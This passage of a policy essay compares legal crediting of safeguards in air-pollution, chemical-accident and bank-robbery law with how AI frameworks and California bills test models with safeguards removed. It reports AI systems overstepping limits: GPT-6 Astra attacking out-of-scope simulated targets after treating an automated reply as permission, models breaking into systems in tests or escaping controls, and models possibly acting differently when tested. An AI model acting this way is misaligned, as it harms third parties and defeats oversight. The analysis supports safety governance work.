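The D.C. Circuit considered the situation in the middle row in 1995. Congress had told EPA to measure potential emissions "considering controls", and companies argued that this included controls required by a state. In *National Mining Association v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, which concerned hazardous pollutants, the court agreed that EPA had not adequately explained why it refused to credit effective state controls. That September, the court relied on that decision to strike down similar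 regulations in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA*. Neither ruling required EPA to credit ineffective controls.

In a memo on the two decisions, EPA said that until it wrote new rules, it would also accept limits that a state or local agency could enforce in law and in practice. An inspector therefore has to be able to check those limits. In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific* (1987), a federal trial court had refused to count a general promise to keep total emissions below a set amount, because it would be almost impossible to verify. Limits on operating hours or fuel are much easier to check.

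AI companies are familiar with this rule because their data centres use diesel generators for backup power. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a site with 50 large generators. If the site ran them without restriction, it could easily emit more than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which is another major-source limit. Developers often accept a binding cap on operating hours or fuel that keeps them just below the limit. *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* (Nasi and Wussow, 2026) reports that EPA's web page for these developers includes methods for doing so.

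Under the emissions rule, unlike the silica rule, safeguards can keep a plant out of the stricter regime, but the owner is then no longer free to remove them. This seems a fair trade, but it has drawbacks. A voluntary filter, however good, doesn't count until its use becomes an obligation, and many plants end up just under the limit. A small change in performance can also change the result. If the filter in the example caught 88% of the solvent instead of 90%, the plant's potential emissions would rise to 10.5 tons and it would be a major source.

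The timing of a protective measure can also matter. According to *What's New in New Source Review?* (National Law Review, 2026), in July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule that lets a company subtract a project's emission cuts from its increases when determining whether it needs a permit. But the court left room for challenges when the cuts and increases don't happen at roughly the same time, so a company that pollutes now and promises to clean up in five years could still lose.

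### Chemical accidents and passive protection

EPA's accident rules require plants that hold large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to work out how far a leak could spread in a worst-case scenario and in at least one more likely "alternative" scenario. The rules treat protective measures differently in the two types of scenario.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (2011) divide protective measures into passive ones, which work "without human, mechanical, or other energy input", and active ones, which need it. A wall around a tank is passive, while a sprinkler is active even if it starts automatically, because it needs water pressure. Only passive measures count as reducing the release in the worst-case scenario.

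To estimate the worst-case release of a toxic gas, the operator must assume that the whole contents of the tank escape in ten minutes. A tank with 10,000 pounds of chlorine would release 1,000 pounds a minute. The rule, as J. J. Keller reproduces it, allows a slower release only if "passive mitigation systems are in place". If the tank is inside a building that would survive the accident, EPA's guidance lets the operator assume that the gas escapes outdoors at 55% of that rate, or 550 pounds a minute. A scrubber, a machine that sucks in chlorine and neutralises it, would not change the worst-case figure because it is not a passive system.

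A wall can also change how the operator models a leak of gas stored as a very cold liquid. Under EPA's *Worst-case release scenarios with gases liquified by refrigeration*, the operator may treat the release as an evaporating liquid if the wall would hold the spill in a pool more than one centimetre deep. Otherwise the operator has to assume that everything turns to gas within ten minutes.

The operator can count the scrubber in the alternative scenario only if it is "capable of withstanding the event that triggered the release" and would still work afterwards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Alternative release scenario analysis* sets this condition for both active and passive measures. If an explosion that ruptures the tank would also cut the scrubber's power, the operator can't count the scrubber. EPA applies the same condition to walls and other passive measures in the worst-case scenario.

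These calculations help determine which of EPA's three sets of duties a plant must follow. A plant can use the lightest, Program 1, only if its worst-case release would not reach any "public receptor", such as a home or school, and it meets other conditions, including a good accident record. A wall that keeps the gas on site can help a plant qualify, but a scrubber can't, no matter how often it has worked.

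The rule is meant to stop a company from assuming, when it plans for a disaster, that its machines will keep running during one. Its drawback is that the worst case exaggerates the danger of a plant with good active protection and gives the owner no reason to improve that protection. EPA reduces this problem by requiring the second scenario, in which a better scrubber lowers the estimated danger. An emergency planner with both results can see how much the danger depends on the equipment working.

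The worst-case calculation can include one measure that depends entirely on people. SCDHEC's *Accidental releases analyzing worst case scenarios*, a summary by South Carolina's environmental agency, notes that operators may also count "administrative controls", such as a written procedure that limits a tank to half its capacity. The operator can then base the calculation on half a tank. Staff could ignore the procedure, but if they follow it, less chlorine can escape even if every machine fails.

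### Bank robbery with an unloaded gun

In 1984, Lamont McLaughlin and a companion robbed a bank in Baltimore. McLaughlin pointed a handgun at the people inside while his companion took about $3,400. The police arrested them outside and found that the gun was unloaded. Federal law raises the maximum sentence for bank robbery from 20 years to 25 if the robber commits an assault or endangers a life with a "dangerous weapon or device".

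McLaughlin's lawyer told the Supreme Court that an unloaded gun was not a dangerous weapon. He argued that if it could ever be one, a jury should decide on the facts of each case. The Justice Department countered in its *Brief for the United States* that a robber can use an unloaded gun as a club, and that showing it makes other people more likely to respond with violence.

In *McLaughlin v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously held that an unloaded handgun is a "dangerous weapon" under the federal bank robbery statute. Justice Stevens gave three reasons. Guns are made and sold for a dangerous use, so the law may presume that a gun is "always dangerous", even when it isn't loaded. Displaying a gun also frightens people and creates an immediate danger of a violent response. Finally, a robber can hit someone with it.

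The ruling therefore classifies the weapon by its type, regardless of whether it was loaded. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a gun was loaded, which they may be unable to do if the robber has thrown it away. However, a robber who empties his gun so that nobody gets shot faces the same maximum sentence as one who loads it, though a judge can still consider the difference when sentencing.

Only the first reason is very relevant to safeguards. The second concerns fear, which matters in a bank because a guard may start shooting. The residents near Three Mile Island made a different argument in court, that fear was itself an injury. The third reason would not apply to a gun that nobody could use as a club.

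According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual*, *McLaughlin* only "partially clarified" the law, which had been uncertain about toy guns, fake bombs and guns that don't work. The Court's second reason could cover toy guns as well as real ones, because a frightened guard can't tell them apart. Its first reason applies poorly to toys, because toymakers don't design their products to hurt people. A drafter who uses "dangerous" in an AI law without explaining what makes a model dangerous could expect similar arguments about models that only look capable.

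### Which protective measures earn credit

No single feature makes a protective measure count under all of these rules. The worst-case scenario excludes most measures that need people or power, but the Clean Air Act accepts a limit on operating hours, even though staff must turn off the machines. It can do so because breaking the limit is illegal and an inspector can detect it. Legal force and easy checking can partly make up for dependence on people. But they don't help if the measure breaks in the accident it is meant to contain, so EPA also requires scrubbers and walls to survive that accident.

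Once a developer has installed a filter or trained a model to refuse, the safeguard needs little further human action, unlike a mask, which a worker has to remember to put on. EPA would call a filter active because it needs a running computer, but that matters less for AI than for chlorine. If a power cut stops a scrubber, the gas keeps escaping, but a power cut at a data centre usually stops the model along with the filter. The greater danger is that the filter crashes and the model keeps answering. A developer can prevent this by making the system refuse every request when the filter is down.

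Most AI safeguards lack the binding force that the Clean Air Act requires. SB 53 makes large developers follow their published safety plans, so a filter described in a plan has some legal backing. But a developer can change its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, whereas a factory can't rewrite its own emissions permit. A company that runs filters voluntarily, without mentioning them in any plan, is in the same position as the plant in the first row of the table, however well the filters work.

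The hardest condition for AI safeguards to meet is surviving the event, because the event is often an attack on the safeguard itself. Unlike a chlorine leak, people trying to jailbreak a model search for gaps and share what they find. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters. In the Hugging Face breach, the models got past the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. A 99% block rate in a test is therefore less stable than a solvent filter's 90% efficiency, because the filter wears out but nobody is trying to defeat it.

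OSHA's exemption for silica-free material suggests that developers could avoid the problem by removing the danger instead of containing it. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model that never learned the dangerous knowledge. A laboratory can analyse a dust sample for silica, but testers have no equally reliable way to show that a model lacks a piece of knowledge. A developer seeking the same treatment would probably have to show that strong attempts to draw the knowledge out, or to reteach it with little training, had failed.

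## How AI frameworks and bills measure capability with safeguards removed

Most AI companies treat safeguards roughly as OSHA treats respirators. They test what a model could do without its safeguards, then decide whether the safeguards are good enough. A few companies instead rate the product with its safeguards in place. An early version of a California bill went further than most companies do by counting abilities that a model would have only after someone modified it.

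### What a helpful-only test measures

A public chatbot usually has both refusal training and filters. Testers can remove one or both, so "safeguards off" can describe quite different tests.

Suppose that two safeguards produce the invented model's 99% block rate. The model itself refuses 80% of harmful requests, and filters stop 95% of the rest. As before, the model succeeds at 30% of the requests that get through:

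| Version tested | Requests that get through, out of 10,000 | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful-only, with no refusals or filters | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Filters off, refusal training still in place | 2,000 | 600 | 6% |
| Deployed product | 100 | 30 | 0.3% |

The helpful-only result matters most if someone steals the weights, because a thief can often train the refusals away. The middle result is closer to what an attacker could do after getting past only the filters. The result for the deployed product shows what people can do with it when they don't look for jailbreaks.

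In ten attempts, the helpful-only version has a 3% chance of failing every time, compared with 54% for the version without filters. A tester who removed only the filters could well conclude that the model can't do the task.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) defines a "pre-mitigation" model as one that doesn't refuse any request. Despite the name, an earlier version without refusals may never have existed, because a developer may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. In that case, the developer has to build a helpful-only version for the test.

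Attempts to remove a model's safeguards don't always stop it from refusing requests. Bowen and colleagues point out that Meta tested models it described as "without guardrails", but they still refused some requests. Retraining a model to stop refusing could also damage the ability being tested. Testers can check for this by comparing the original and retrained versions on questions that neither refuses. When Bowen and colleagues made helpful-only versions of Meta's Llama 3 models, the new versions refused much less and kept their accuracy on a multiple-choice chemistry test. Keeping such a version is also a security risk, since anyone who steals it gets a model with the safeguards already removed.

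A helpful-only model is less suitable for measuring propensity, because training a model to comply with everything may change what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A developer that wants to know whether its product will attack a stranger's computer should therefore test the model it plans to release and switch off only the filters that would hide the behaviour.

### Where the frameworks count safeguards

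METR's December 2025 collection quotes the thresholds in most company frameworks of the time, along with the EU code of practice. Some companies have since revised their frameworks, so the table gives the version or year of each text. For example, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026.

| Framework | What the threshold describes | Before or after safeguards | Where safeguards count |
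| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | "High" and "Critical" capabilities | Before | In deciding whether to release a High model, and already during development for a Critical one |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (2026) | Capabilities such as automating AI research | Before | In Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (2025) | "Critical Capability Levels" | Before | In the response once a model reaches a level |
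| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | How far a model helps bring about a catastrophic outcome | Partly after | In the risk level itself, which safeguards can lower |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | How often the system answers restricted requests | After | In the test result |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter (2025) | Risk tiers based on capabilities, with other measures optional | Mostly before | In deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

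Google DeepMind's framework words this most clearly. It defines its capability levels as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", so even an effective filter can't keep a model below a level.

OpenAI also leaves safeguards out of its capability ratings. It rates a model High or Critical based on what the model can do, then separately estimates how likely severe harm is in actual use, with threat models that "take our safeguards into account". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that GPT-6 Astra is Critical because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The public version is still rated Critical, even though it refuses advanced hacking requests.

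xAI took nearly the opposite approach in August 2025. It set a limit on what the deployed system does, which was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as requests for help with weapons. The invented model would pass easily, because only 1 in 100 harmful requests gets through. A much weaker model that tried to answer everything would fail, even if all its answers were useless. This kind of test measures how well the safeguards work, and says little about what would happen if they failed. In METR's survey, xAI is one of nine companies with capability thresholds but isn't one of the seven that commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities in tests.

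Microsoft's framework mixes the two approaches in one scale. It rates a model "low" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the model "either does not respond to queries" about such attacks or gives only public information. The higher levels depend on how much the model helps an attacker. Read literally, the lowest level would include a very capable model that always refuses. Microsoft commits to bringing out a model's full capabilities, so its testers presumably keep testing after a refusal, but the definition of the level doesn't require them to.

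Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes, works out scenarios that could lead to them, and rates a model by how much it would help someone carry out a scenario. Under its framework, Meta cannot release a model rated high until safeguards bring the rating down to moderate. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical level and it cannot mitigate the risk. A model rated moderate might therefore have little dangerous ability, or it might have a lot of dangerous ability and good safeguards.

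Anthropic's policy has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version linked each level of capability to required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if it was sufficiently far below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had added the required safeguards and checked that the model didn't need stronger ones.

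Anthropic (2026) introduced the third version of its policy in February to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The policy now relies on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic argues for an overall conclusion about the danger. In its section on AI systems that act against their developer's wishes, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, combines claims about the models with claims about the protections around them. For example, it claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic's measures would probably prevent a catastrophe from some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic also changed two of its capability thresholds, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Comparisons with its earlier results therefore have to allow for changes in the policy as well as in the models.

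The EU code requires companies to define risk tiers by capability, and lets them add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. When a company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it takes its safeguards into account but must leave a safety margin in case someone gets around them.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, recommend pairing every risk threshold with a safeguard threshold. If a model reaches the risk threshold, the company should pause unless the model's safeguards meet the safeguard threshold. Suppose the risk threshold is a 50% chance of at least one success in 20 tries with safeguards off, and the safeguard threshold is letting through at most 1 harmful request in 1,000. The invented model reaches the risk threshold, but its safeguards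 let through 10 harmful requests in 1,000, so the company would have to improve them before release.

Few companies are nearly this specific. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice. But an outsider usually can't tell from the framework whether a 99% block rate is good enough.

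### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI's first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. In each area, the company would rate a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, once before safeguards were added and once after. For the first rating, testers were supposed to look for the worst known case, including in versions of the model they had specially trained for misuse.

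OpenAI could release a model only if every score after mitigation was medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if every such score was high or lower. A high score before mitigation meant that OpenAI needed stronger security, because a thief might get the model without its protections. If a model scored high for cybersecurity before mitigation and medium afterwards, for example, OpenAI could release it but would have to guard the weights more carefully.

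OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced a second version of the framework, which dropped the low and medium ratings and the separate score after mitigation. It kept High and Critical as descriptions of capability, so safeguards can no longer change a model's rating, though they can still make the model acceptable to release.

Fortune (2025) reported this as a loosening of the rules. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release a model above "medium risk", and now it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. But the old limit applied to the score after mitigation, so OpenAI could already have released a model that scored high before mitigation and medium afterwards. Much of the apparent change arises because "high" now refers to the model without safeguards rather than with them. Fortune also reported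 the more substantial change that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

In August 2026, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun to revise its framework again after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for hacking. Constantin also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring had added about 20% to its computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day as Constantin's article, announced stronger monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

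"With safeguards" can also refer to protections used before a model is released. Filters on a public chatbot don't stop a model from breaking into another company's computers during an internal test, as OpenAI's models did in July, and testing only the finished product would miss dangers that arise before release. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described separate protections for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the training environment to test its barriers. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI says it evaluates both the model and its safeguards each time.

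### SB 1047 and capabilities that appear after modification

California's SB 1047, a forerunner of SB 53, originally took the unprotected model as its starting point and then went further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the bill's March 2024 text, gives its definition of a "hazardous capability". A model had one if someone could use it to cause any of the following harms, and the harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a model of this kind:

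- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage from a model that autonomously does something that would be a crime for a human;
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The definition covered a capability even if it "would not manifest but for fine tuning and posttraining modifications" by outside experts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which can remove its refusals or teach it new skills. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the definition by showing that its model always refused. Showing that a helpful-only version failed might not have been enough either, if an expert could have taught that version to succeed.

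The definition determined which duties applied. Before training a large model, a developer had to consider whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and later modifications. A developer that couldn't do so had to put cybersecurity protections, a shutdown mechanism and a written safety protocol in place before training, and test the model afterwards. If it still couldn't make the determination, it needed reasonable safeguards before releasing the model.

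The invented model would probably have met the bill's definition if a successful attack on the water utility could do $500 million of damage. Its 99% block rate would have made no difference, because the definition ignored safeguards. The bill assessed safeguards separately, and there the block rate could have helped the developer show that they were reasonable.

The March definition set no clear limit on how much work the outside experts could do. With enough new data and computing power, they could presumably give almost any large model a dangerous skill, so a developer would have struggled to rule that out even for a model that was harmless when released.

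According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), by June the committee's amendments had removed the bill's exemption for developers who could make a positive safety determination. The bill now covered a model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million. The developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing a "critical harm", put reasonable safeguards in place, and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained.

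The June text still covered "post-training modification", which it defined to include giving a model new tools and "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse or misbehavior". The developer's duties extended to modified copies, but the amended bill set a limit. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 30% of the original threshold, created a new covered model and became its developer. Below that amount, the modified copy was still a "derivative" of the original. The original developer was therefore expected to plan for an expert removing the model's refusals with a small amount of training, but a company that spent tens of millions of dollars retraining the model was responsible for the result.

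A later version, which Bowen and colleagues quote, required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent models and their derivatives from posing unreasonable risks. It did not explicitly require developers to compare results with and without safeguards, although Bowen and colleagues think the board it would have created might have asked for this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

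SB 53 dropped most of this structure. It doesn't define hazardous capability or count abilities that appear only after modification. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it decides whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", how it applies mitigations, and how it reviews whether they are adequate. The law doesn't specify whether testers should remove the safeguards first, so a developer could follow Google DeepMind's approach or xAI's, as long as it published its choice and kept to it. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

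SB 53 also covers fewer incidents. It requires developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if the theft causes an injury. The June text of SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had been hurt. That text also counted damage from cyberattacks across "multiple related incidents", while SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident.

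### The proposal to publish both results

In their 2025 paper, Bowen and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, argued that companies should report results with and without safeguards. They consider four possible combinations:

| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to release, even with public weights | May be safe for now, but a more capable successor would need better safeguards |
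| Dangerous capability found | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, if the company protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

The invented model belongs in the bottom left cell. If a company published only the result with safeguards on, readers couldn't distinguish this model from one in the top left cell, whose weights might be safe to release.

Bowen and colleagues then looked at what companies had published about their models. OpenAI did best, because its report on o1, a 2024 model, compared versions with and without mitigation on weapons-related tasks. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without specifying how often they refused, and had not published matching results for the protected models. Google had tested only the protected version of Gemini 1.5. This was a particular concern because Google let customers fine-tune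 that model on any data, so they could easily have removed its safeguards.

The companies that released their models' weights published less. Meta publicly described its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 in a single sentence that did not make clear which version it had tested. Alibaba reported a cursory test of a Qwen model with safeguards, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for V3. Outside evaluators, including METR and the UK institute, had mostly tested models with safeguards, possibly because they had no access to other versions.

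Bowen and colleagues had the same problem in their own experiment, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions as a substitute for a helpful-only test. The questions cover knowledge that could help with weapons but are mild enough that models almost never refuse them. To test the safeguards, they had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, then kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe.

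| Model | Correct multiple-choice answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

GPT-4o scored about the same as o1 on knowledge but complied several times as often. Claude complied about as often as o1 but scored lower on knowledge. Either column alone would therefore make two quite different models look alike.

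The experiment is less useful for deciding whether any of these models was dangerous. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of the work, uses cutoffs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance and describes them as arbitrary. With a knowledge cutoff of 80%, none of the four models would have counted as dangerous. The sample was small, at 39 requests. A model that complied with 5 of them could have a true compliance rate anywhere from about 4% to 27%, so the test couldn't show that its rate was below 20%. Someone can also answer multiple-choice questions about chemistry without being able to make anything.

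They recommend that, besides publishing two numbers, companies test how easily people can get around the safeguards and at least disclose whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If the details are too dangerous to publish, companies should give them to a government body, which would also get access to the models without safeguards.

Some of this had happened by 2026. AISI says that, as a "trusted testing partner", it can disable developers' filters to bring out a model's underlying capabilities. It could seldom do this in the period Bowen and colleagues surveyed. OpenAI gives the same reason for letting AISI switch off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. This is still short of full access, because a model without filters may keep its refusal training.

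Companies have also become more careful about what they conclude from tests that find no failures. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on that model, OpenAI revised the section on alignment, which concerns whether the model behaves as its developers intend. In the revised section, it warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Bowen and colleagues had similarly argued that people testing a model with safeguards can't try every jailbreak, so the harm they find is only a lower bound.

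Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report includes evaluations of its monitoring as well as claims about its models, so readers can consider the two separately. OpenAI's November post also describes evaluating both. But running both tests does not by itself meet the proposal, which was for companies to publish both results in a form that outsiders can compare.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

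Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it in a simulated security exercise with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. The targets were all simulated, but they were outside the scope of the exercise.

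The 29.2% mainly measures propensity, because nobody had asked Astra to attack those targets. The figure doesn't describe the public product, since OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block this behaviour. The published comparison covers only runs without the classifiers, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards would have blocked it.

AISI also tried clearer instructions stating that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. The reply is a weak justification for attacking third parties, though someone could argue that it gave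 Astra partial permission in those runs.

The main limitation is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result. AISI concluded only that it was "possible" the model would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It added that developers may need sandboxing and monitoring as well as filters. Sandboxing and monitoring could also become less reliable, it said, as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

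A later AISI test measured capability more directly, because the models were told to break in. The target, "Zero Energy", was a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it could finish. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 12 successes are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can do the task reliably under the test's conditions, although they are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%.

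Those conditions favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. One of Windows' main security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. However, AISI noted that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so many attackers with an unprotected copy could afford to try more than once.

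AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also noted that a real attacker would have to deal with the developer's safeguards and monitoring, find a way into the network, and avoid any security team watching for intruders.

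## Whether safeguards should be disregarded, and at what stage they should count

AISI measured what the Astra models can do with their safeguards disabled, which is very different from what a member of the public could do with them. Whether the results are alarming depends largely on whether one counts the safeguards. It is probably best to ignore safeguards when deciding whether a model falls under a rule and to count them when deciding whether the developer may go ahead. Some cases are harder, such as models whose weights anyone can download and models that never learned the dangerous material.

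### The argument for ignoring safeguards at first

Safeguards can fail, and people can remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of downloadable text models to disable their safeguards. A developer that keeps its weights private is better protected, but its filters can still miss a request, someone can steal the weights, and the developer may run a model with reduced safeguards for research, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach.

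A model keeps its capabilities when its safeguards are removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier research that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b is an example. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave it written questions about biological threats on which human experts score roughly 20%. The public version scored zero because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to comply, and to do better at biology, scored higher than the experts.

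A coverage test that counts safeguards is also circular, because the test is meant to find the models that need safeguards. With its safeguards on, the invented model completes the task in 0 of 10 attempts and falls outside the rule. Its developer may then switch the safeguards off, since no rule requires them. The model then succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and falls under the rule again.

A drafter could avoid this circularity by counting only safeguards that the developer has a legal duty to keep, as American air-pollution law does with factory filters. But a regulator would then have to check that the safeguards work and that the developer hasn't removed them, so the developer would have most of the duties of a covered company anyway.

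### Objections and replies

One objection to disregarding safeguards is that the model without them is hypothetical, since the public can't use it. The majority in *Sutton* objected similarly to judging people as if they were untreated. The objection is weaker for AI because a developer can build the unprotected version and test it. It gets stronger when testers add abilities to a model as well as removing its refusals. Wallace and colleagues assumed an expert attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. A rule should therefore limit how much effort testers must assume an attacker would make, which the first version of SB 1047 didn't clearly do.

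Someone could also argue that only the deployed product's risk matters, because only the product can hurt people. This is a good reason to test the product, but it leaves out stolen weights and models that a company uses internally. Bowen and colleagues discuss a related view, that a company can stop testing once it has a convincing argument either that the unprotected model can't do the harm or that the protected one reliably refuses. They reply that companies need both results to plan for worst cases and for more capable models.

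The rule might also cover too many models. As models improve, nearly all the leading ones may be dangerous without safeguards, including those with excellent filters. How much this matters depends on what coverage requires, as with the ADA. If each covered model needs $2 million a year of testing and reporting, covering 15 well-protected models unnecessarily costs $30 million a year, which is a modest price for finding a developer whose filters don't work as claimed. If coverage means that a developer can't release its model, unnecessarily covering those 15 could cost billions. A drafter who wants a narrower rule can raise the capability threshold or exclude help that people can already get from books and websites, without having to trust a developer's account of its own filters.

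The most serious objection to ignoring safeguards when deciding which models a rule covers is that developers lose a reason to build good ones. However, developers still have a stronger reason if safeguards count at the next stage, when deciding whether a model may be released. Suppose two models are equally capable, but one developer blocks 99.99% of harmful requests and the other blocks 90%. If only the first may release its model, it gains far more than it would from being exempt from paperwork. This works only if developers know how good their safeguards have to be, and most company frameworks don't specify that. A law that ignores safeguards when deciding coverage therefore needs a fairly precise test of whether they are adequate.

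### Released weights

Someone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Casper and colleagues think that technical protections can at best make such changes more laborious. The developer also can't take the model back. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b this way, because people download it more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

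For released weights, the risk after safeguards is therefore close to the risk before them. The invented model's 99% block rate would provide very little protection, and an attacker could expect to succeed in about 30% of attempts. If the unprotected model is too dangerous for the public, the developer shouldn't release its weights, however good the filters are.

OpenAI took roughly this approach before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could train the larger model to reach OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry or for hacking. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what downloadable models can do in biology. It concluded that the model would stay below High, and that another downloadable model already did about as well on most biology tests.

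Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made one version of the model as capable as they could in biology and another as capable as they could in hacking. They compared the biology version with o3, an earlier OpenAI model rated below High. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others, and did about as well as o3 in tests with SecureBio, a non-profit. The hacking version couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

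They also estimated that the model would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking problems at least once. That many tries might be practical in private but would probably deter an attacker on a live system.

The study is good evidence of what an attacker could have done with gpt-oss in 2025, but OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that larger training sets or better tools might have produced a more dangerous version. Those tools will probably improve, and the weights will still be available. Wallace and colleagues also expect that even small downloadable models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

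The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER bill accounts for the difference between hosted and released models by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

### Dangerous knowledge that a model never learned

Filtering training data is also a safeguard, but if it works, removing the other safeguards reveals nothing dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

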